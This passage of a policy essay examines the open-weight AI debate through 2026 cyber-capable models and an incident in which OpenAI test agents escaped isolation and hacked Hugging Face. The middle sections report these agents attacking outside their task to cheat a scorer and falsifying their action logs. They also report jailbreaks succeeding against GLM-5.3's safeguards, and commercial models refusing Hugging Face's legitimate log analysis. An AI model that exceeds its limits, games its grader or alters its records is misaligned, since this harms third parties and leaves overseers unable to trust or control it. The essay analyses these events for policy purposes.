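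This spread is harder to stop because training a model to a given level of ability takes less computing power each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the amount needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. That estimate may be too high. A commenter on the forum version objected that a few unusually wasteful models drive the result. But even a much slower fall would let many more developers match today's abilities within a few years.

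Jernite's evidence about cheap open models therefore weakens the case for regulating only a handful of companies, but it also strengthens the worry about what happens after release. Because of the lag, restricting a model such as Anthropic's Mythos can still give defenders some months to repair their systems.

### Whether scale still matters

General ability might still depend on size, even if small models do well on individual tests. Jernite conceded an "undeniable trend" of larger and more expensive models leading on harder benchmarks. But next to the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" he added "BUT GPT-4.5", a reference to a very large OpenAI model from early 2025.

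Later figures support him on that example. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (137 against 149). o3's higher score came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

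Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. California and New York use that threshold to identify frontier models, so their rules could miss some of the strongest. Anthropic wants to lower it to 10^25, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even that might miss leading open models, since Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times higher, roughly in line with Jernite's claim that American models cost ten times as much to train.

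Scale can still matter. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

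That supports Jernite's worry about concentration better than his examples of cheap models do, since a company may need enormous resources to discover how to train even a modest model. It gives less support to his view that the leaders stay ahead because of user data. Synthetic data and practice tasks partly substitute for records of real use, and Jernite himself listed synthetic data among the big ideas of the past decade. He gave no measurement of how much user data adds.

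### Open tools for present harms

The Open Safeguard Hackathon of December 2025 put Jernite's priorities into practice by applying open tools to harms people already face online. Platforms that moderate private messages benefit from running and adjusting a filter themselves, and small ones have the most to gain because they can't afford to build one from scratch. However, hackathons mostly produce prototypes, which protect users only if platforms adopt and maintain them.

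## Restricted cybersecurity models and the attack on Hugging Face, April to December 2026

Hugging Face had accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk in its comments on the EU Code, and in 2026 that risk became central to the dispute over open models. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, so it gave Mythos only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to let them find flaws before attackers had similar tools. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. When Anthropic released a more heavily guarded model, Fable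 5, to the public in June, it kept the cyber-capable version of Mythos for Glasswing members (Insurance Journal, 2026).

### The April post

Jernite responded to Mythos on 21 April with *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on the Hugging Face blog. Plushcap's listing names him as an author alongside his colleague Margaret Mitchell and Delangue, the chief executive. They argued that Mythos mattered less than the system it was part of, which combined a model trained on large amounts of software data with computing power, speed, some autonomy, and "scaffolding", the surrounding program that lets a model use tools and check its results. They said other people could build comparable systems, perhaps more cheaply, by putting smaller models into tools designed by security experts. The post does not test that last claim. They did not ask Anthropic to publish the model's weights.

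Their case for openness starts from how people fix software. Somebody has to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate with everyone affected and get the patch to users. Many people share this work in an open project, while a closed vendor does it all alone and can become a single point of failure. They also argued that secrecy protects code less than it used to, because AI helps attackers work out how a program functions from its compiled code. Much old firmware is closed and no longer maintained. They added that when companies reward engineers for shipping many features, using AI may fill their private code with new flaws that no outsider can repair.

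They then discussed agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. Mythos appeared able to work with almost full autonomy, which they said they had advised against "due to the potential loss of control". They preferred semi-autonomous agents, where people decide in advance which kinds of action are allowed and approve certain steps. An organisation could run such an agent on its own machines and read a record of what it did. They thought open components made this much easier, since human approval means little if the approver cannot see what the agent is doing.

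### From open code to open weights

Most of this argument is about code and does not easily apply to model weights. The maintainers of an open project can share those four jobs while using a closed model, if they have access to one. Seger and colleagues objected in 2023 that nobody can patch a released model the way maintainers patch a project's code, and the April post contains no answer to this objection.

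Open code also has a weakness that stronger models make worse. Attackers can use a published patch to locate the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on systems that haven't been updated. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks of this kind. Sharing detection and verification among many people doesn't help much if users are slow to install the patches.

If a modest model in a good system can rival Mythos, restricting Mythos achieves less than Anthropic hoped. But a freely available model would then also be more useful to someone building a system to attack people.

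The post's best argument for open weights is that an organisation running its own model decides which security tasks the model will perform. Being able to inspect the agent is a weaker reason, because most of what a supervisor needs to see is in the scaffolding and logs, which can be open even when the model is closed. Access to the weights is not enough to explain why a model took a particular step.

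### The July attack

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had loosened the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep them isolated, but they reached the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. The agents obtained some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Hugging Face did not yet know whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack logs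 with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

### Defenders and their access to models

The blocked requests are strong evidence for what Jernite and his co-authors had said about control. Hugging Face had an obviously legitimate reason to ask for help, but it could not use the models it tried first, which *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Using its own copy of GLM-5.2 also kept the attack data and the exposed credentials inside the company. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused a development team's security requests, including a scan of a program called OpenWorker, according to *Open Models, Open Harnesses,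 Open Security*, a letter from the head of the team.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some of this work because a security professional testing a client's defences performs many of the same actions as an attacker, and only the person's identity and authorisation distinguish the two. Anthropic expected to keep blocking such actions in Fable 5 until it could better limit them to people it knew to be legitimate.

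Better identity checks could therefore solve part of the problem without open weights. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes technology that would let a company prove that logs came from its own servers and that the request came from its security team. The provider could then grant a narrow exception. This is a sensible idea, but the provider would still make the decision, and a company under attack can't wait long for one. Approved-user lists are also limited because, as ORF Middle East points out, nobody drawing one up can anticipate who will be attacked next.

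Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its founders went further. Thomas Wolf reiterated that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence, according to The Stack. Delangue predicted that AI security would become a huge market in which open models would probably "be kings", The Next Web reported. Both men have a commercial interest in the success of open models, and neither was speaking for Jernite.

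The episode is weaker evidence for publishing the most dangerous models. A model some months behind the best closed ones was good enough to read the attacker's logs, which is a different task from building an attack. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had found GLM-5.2 the most cyber-capable open-weight model it tested. Hugging Face also had the hardware and specialists to run it, both of which a small firm might have lacked.

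### Whether OpenAI lost control

A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the July attack, because the models were closed and OpenAI never intended one of them for release. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack until Hugging Face published its disclosure. Anyone who doubts that closed development is enough to keep the public safe can cite this case.

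But it also counts heavily against Hugging Face's remark of March 2025 that loss of control was closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. That remark and the April 2026 warning about "potential loss of control" probably refer to different things, though they look contradictory. In 2025 the company objected to making loss of control, "as defined" in a draft of the EU Code, a compulsory subject for testing. The April warning was about a more ordinary failure, in which an agent acts without enough human supervision. Only the April text has Jernite's name on it, so the two texts can't prove that he changed his mind.

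The July attack fits part of the definition in the final Code, because for several days OpenAI could not reliably direct its own agents. It does not meet the narrower definition in the 2026 safety report, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model and restricted access to it.

Experts disagreed about whether to call the system's behaviour "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Alan Woodward said the system had done what OpenAI asked and cheated along the way. Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, called the behaviour "obedience, not rebellion" and placed responsibility on the people who set the goal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, replied in Scientific American that hacking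 another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. He was willing to call the behaviour rogue in the sense that nobody had intended it.

METR's findings favour Hobbhahn's view. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and they joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they wrongly expected the scorer to check those records. About 7% of the records that METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. Loss of control does not require malice, because an agent that pursues an ordinary goal, ignores its limits and alters its logs is already hard to supervise.

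In December 2024 Jernite complained that the EU's drafters gave no account of how loss of control would cause harm. There is now at least one such account, with a victim and a timeline. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent one. The attack did limited damage and was far from a permanent loss of human control. Still, after July, calling loss of control science fiction is no longer a good reason to leave it out of compulsory testing.

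The attack also exposes a problem with the April post's remedy, semi-autonomous agents. Such agents are safe only if the limits on their actions hold, and OpenAI's agents got around the limits it had set. Human approval would be hard to apply in a test like this one, for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and a reviewer reading falsified logs could approve actions that should have been rejected. Jernite and his co-authors were right to warn against near-full autonomy, but semi-autonomy depends on the same technical work on containment and monitoring that people worried about loss of control have called for.

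### The case for restricted release in 2026

Those who favour restriction now have better evidence than Seger and colleagues had in 2023. Much of it is in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which does not call for a ban. Researchers from Hugging Face, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Safety contributed to the paper. Casper and colleagues value open models for research and for spreading power more widely, but they describe several ways in which releasing a model removes its developer's options.

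First, users can remove the safeguards, as Seger and colleagues had warned. Filters around a model are the easiest to switch off. Training the model to refuse is somewhat more durable, but Casper and colleagues say enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make tampering difficult.

Second, the developer cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Taking the files down would make new copies harder to find but leave existing ones in use.

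The developer of a downloaded model also cannot watch for abuse or ban abusers, because users don't need an account with the developer to run it. Anthropic, by contrast, screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons and can shut accounts down, as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

The release of GLM-5.3 turned these general points into an active dispute. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai first limited the model to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, quoted an AI governance researcher who believed it was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying open weights on safety grounds. Z.ai published the weights under a permissive licence after two weeks of evaluation, according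 to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

On 29 September, Anthropic published an assessment in which Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos, was good at building complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's guarded models. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the abilities available to malicious people, though they acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

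Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so Jernite's old question about who checks a company's claims applies. Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims, since anyone can download GLM-5.3 and try to get past its safeguards, and a US government testing centre had published its own assessment twelve days earlier. Anthropic's side of the comparison is harder to verify because outsiders cannot test Mythos as freely.

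Critics of the warning could also point out that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. This is useful evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is short and attribution is difficult. Hugging Face studied its attackers closely in July and still could not tell which model they were using, or whether it was open or closed.

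A fairer test of restriction is how much time it gave defenders. About four months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, and Glasswing's defenders found thousands of flaws in that time. That is a real benefit, even if users have not yet installed all the fixes, but it lasts only until a competitor releases a similar model. The case for restricted release therefore depends on persuading or compelling several developers in different countries to hold back their models too.

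Company interests are also more mixed than Jernite's critique would suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes a letter in favour of open weights signed by companies including Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten knew of no AI safety organisation that had made opposing open weights central to its campaigning. Restriction may still favour a few large developers, but many of the largest technology companies evidently expect to gain from open models.

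### Release in stages

Several proposals fall between full release and permanent secrecy. One of them, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), comes from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes weights itself. The company would assess both what a model can do, including after someone has removed its safeguards, and whether the outside world is ready for it. It would begin with monitored access and vetted defenders, then widen access when the evidence supports it. A model too risky to publish today might become safe to publish after defenders have repaired their systems.

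Thinking Machines applied part of this approach to its own model, Inkling. Staff ran internal tests, brought in four outside organisations and deliberately trained the model to bring out its most harmful abilities. They concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. This is close to the marginal-risk method Jernite helped develop in 2024. When many developers use that method in turn, each release raises the baseline for the next, so small increases could add up to a level of risk that no one would have accepted all at once. Thinking Machines partly allowed for this by also considering whether Inkling would make existing harmful abilities easier to use.

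The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts more of the burden on the developer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers of access based on a rigorous risk assessment, with open release only where credible evidence shows that the developer can reduce the risks effectively. They don't accept the lack of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. They also recognise that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous, and that outsiders cannot verify how well companies follow their own safety frameworks. A system of tiers would need an independent judge, and they found no commonly adopted standard that such a judge could apply.

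In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guessed that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He put COVID-19's death toll at 30 million and the added chance of such a pandemic at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so his total requires a chance nearer 0.3%, or deadlier pandemics. He called the estimate very uncertain.

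Greenblatt nevertheless thought the benefits probably outweighed this cost. Outside researchers can retrain open-weight models and examine their internal workings, which helps them study how to keep later, far more powerful systems under control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, so by his calculation even a small reduction would save many lives. He would not campaign for such releases, and expected open weights to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive independently.

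Greenblatt's conclusion is more favorable to open models than many of Jernite's critics would accept, but it depends on taking loss of control very seriously. A reader who finds takeover implausible would still count the deaths but see much less benefit to weigh against them. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, which are less dangerous to publish. Greenblatt agreed that the research benefit was uncertain, and had already noted that it would shrink substantially if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

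### Admitting outsiders to closed laboratories

OpenAI gave METR some of that access after the July attack. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and read over a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. Published weights could not have replaced this work, because the important evidence was in OpenAI's internal logs.

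OpenAI kept considerable power over the result. It set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the company's own handling of the attack. It could also remove non-public information and limited how much of the agents' original reasoning METR could quote. METR said that, except where noted, these redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It stood by its findings but, to its credit, acknowledged that the wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its judgement calls during editing. The arrangement illustrates Jernite's concern about scrutiny that depends on a company's permission.

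Soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR called on AI companies to systematically log misbehaviour by agents and to investigate the most serious cases in depth, as the technology news site The Decoder reported. METR wanted independent researchers to ideally run those investigations, or at least review them.

Investigations like the one at OpenAI address part of Jernite's case for openness. Invited researchers can study unreleased models and see how a company uses them, which nobody can do by downloading a model. But the company admits only a small group, and outside researchers who doubt the group's findings cannot repeat the work. If the model were open-weight, they could do so without anyone's permission, provided they had suitable hardware.
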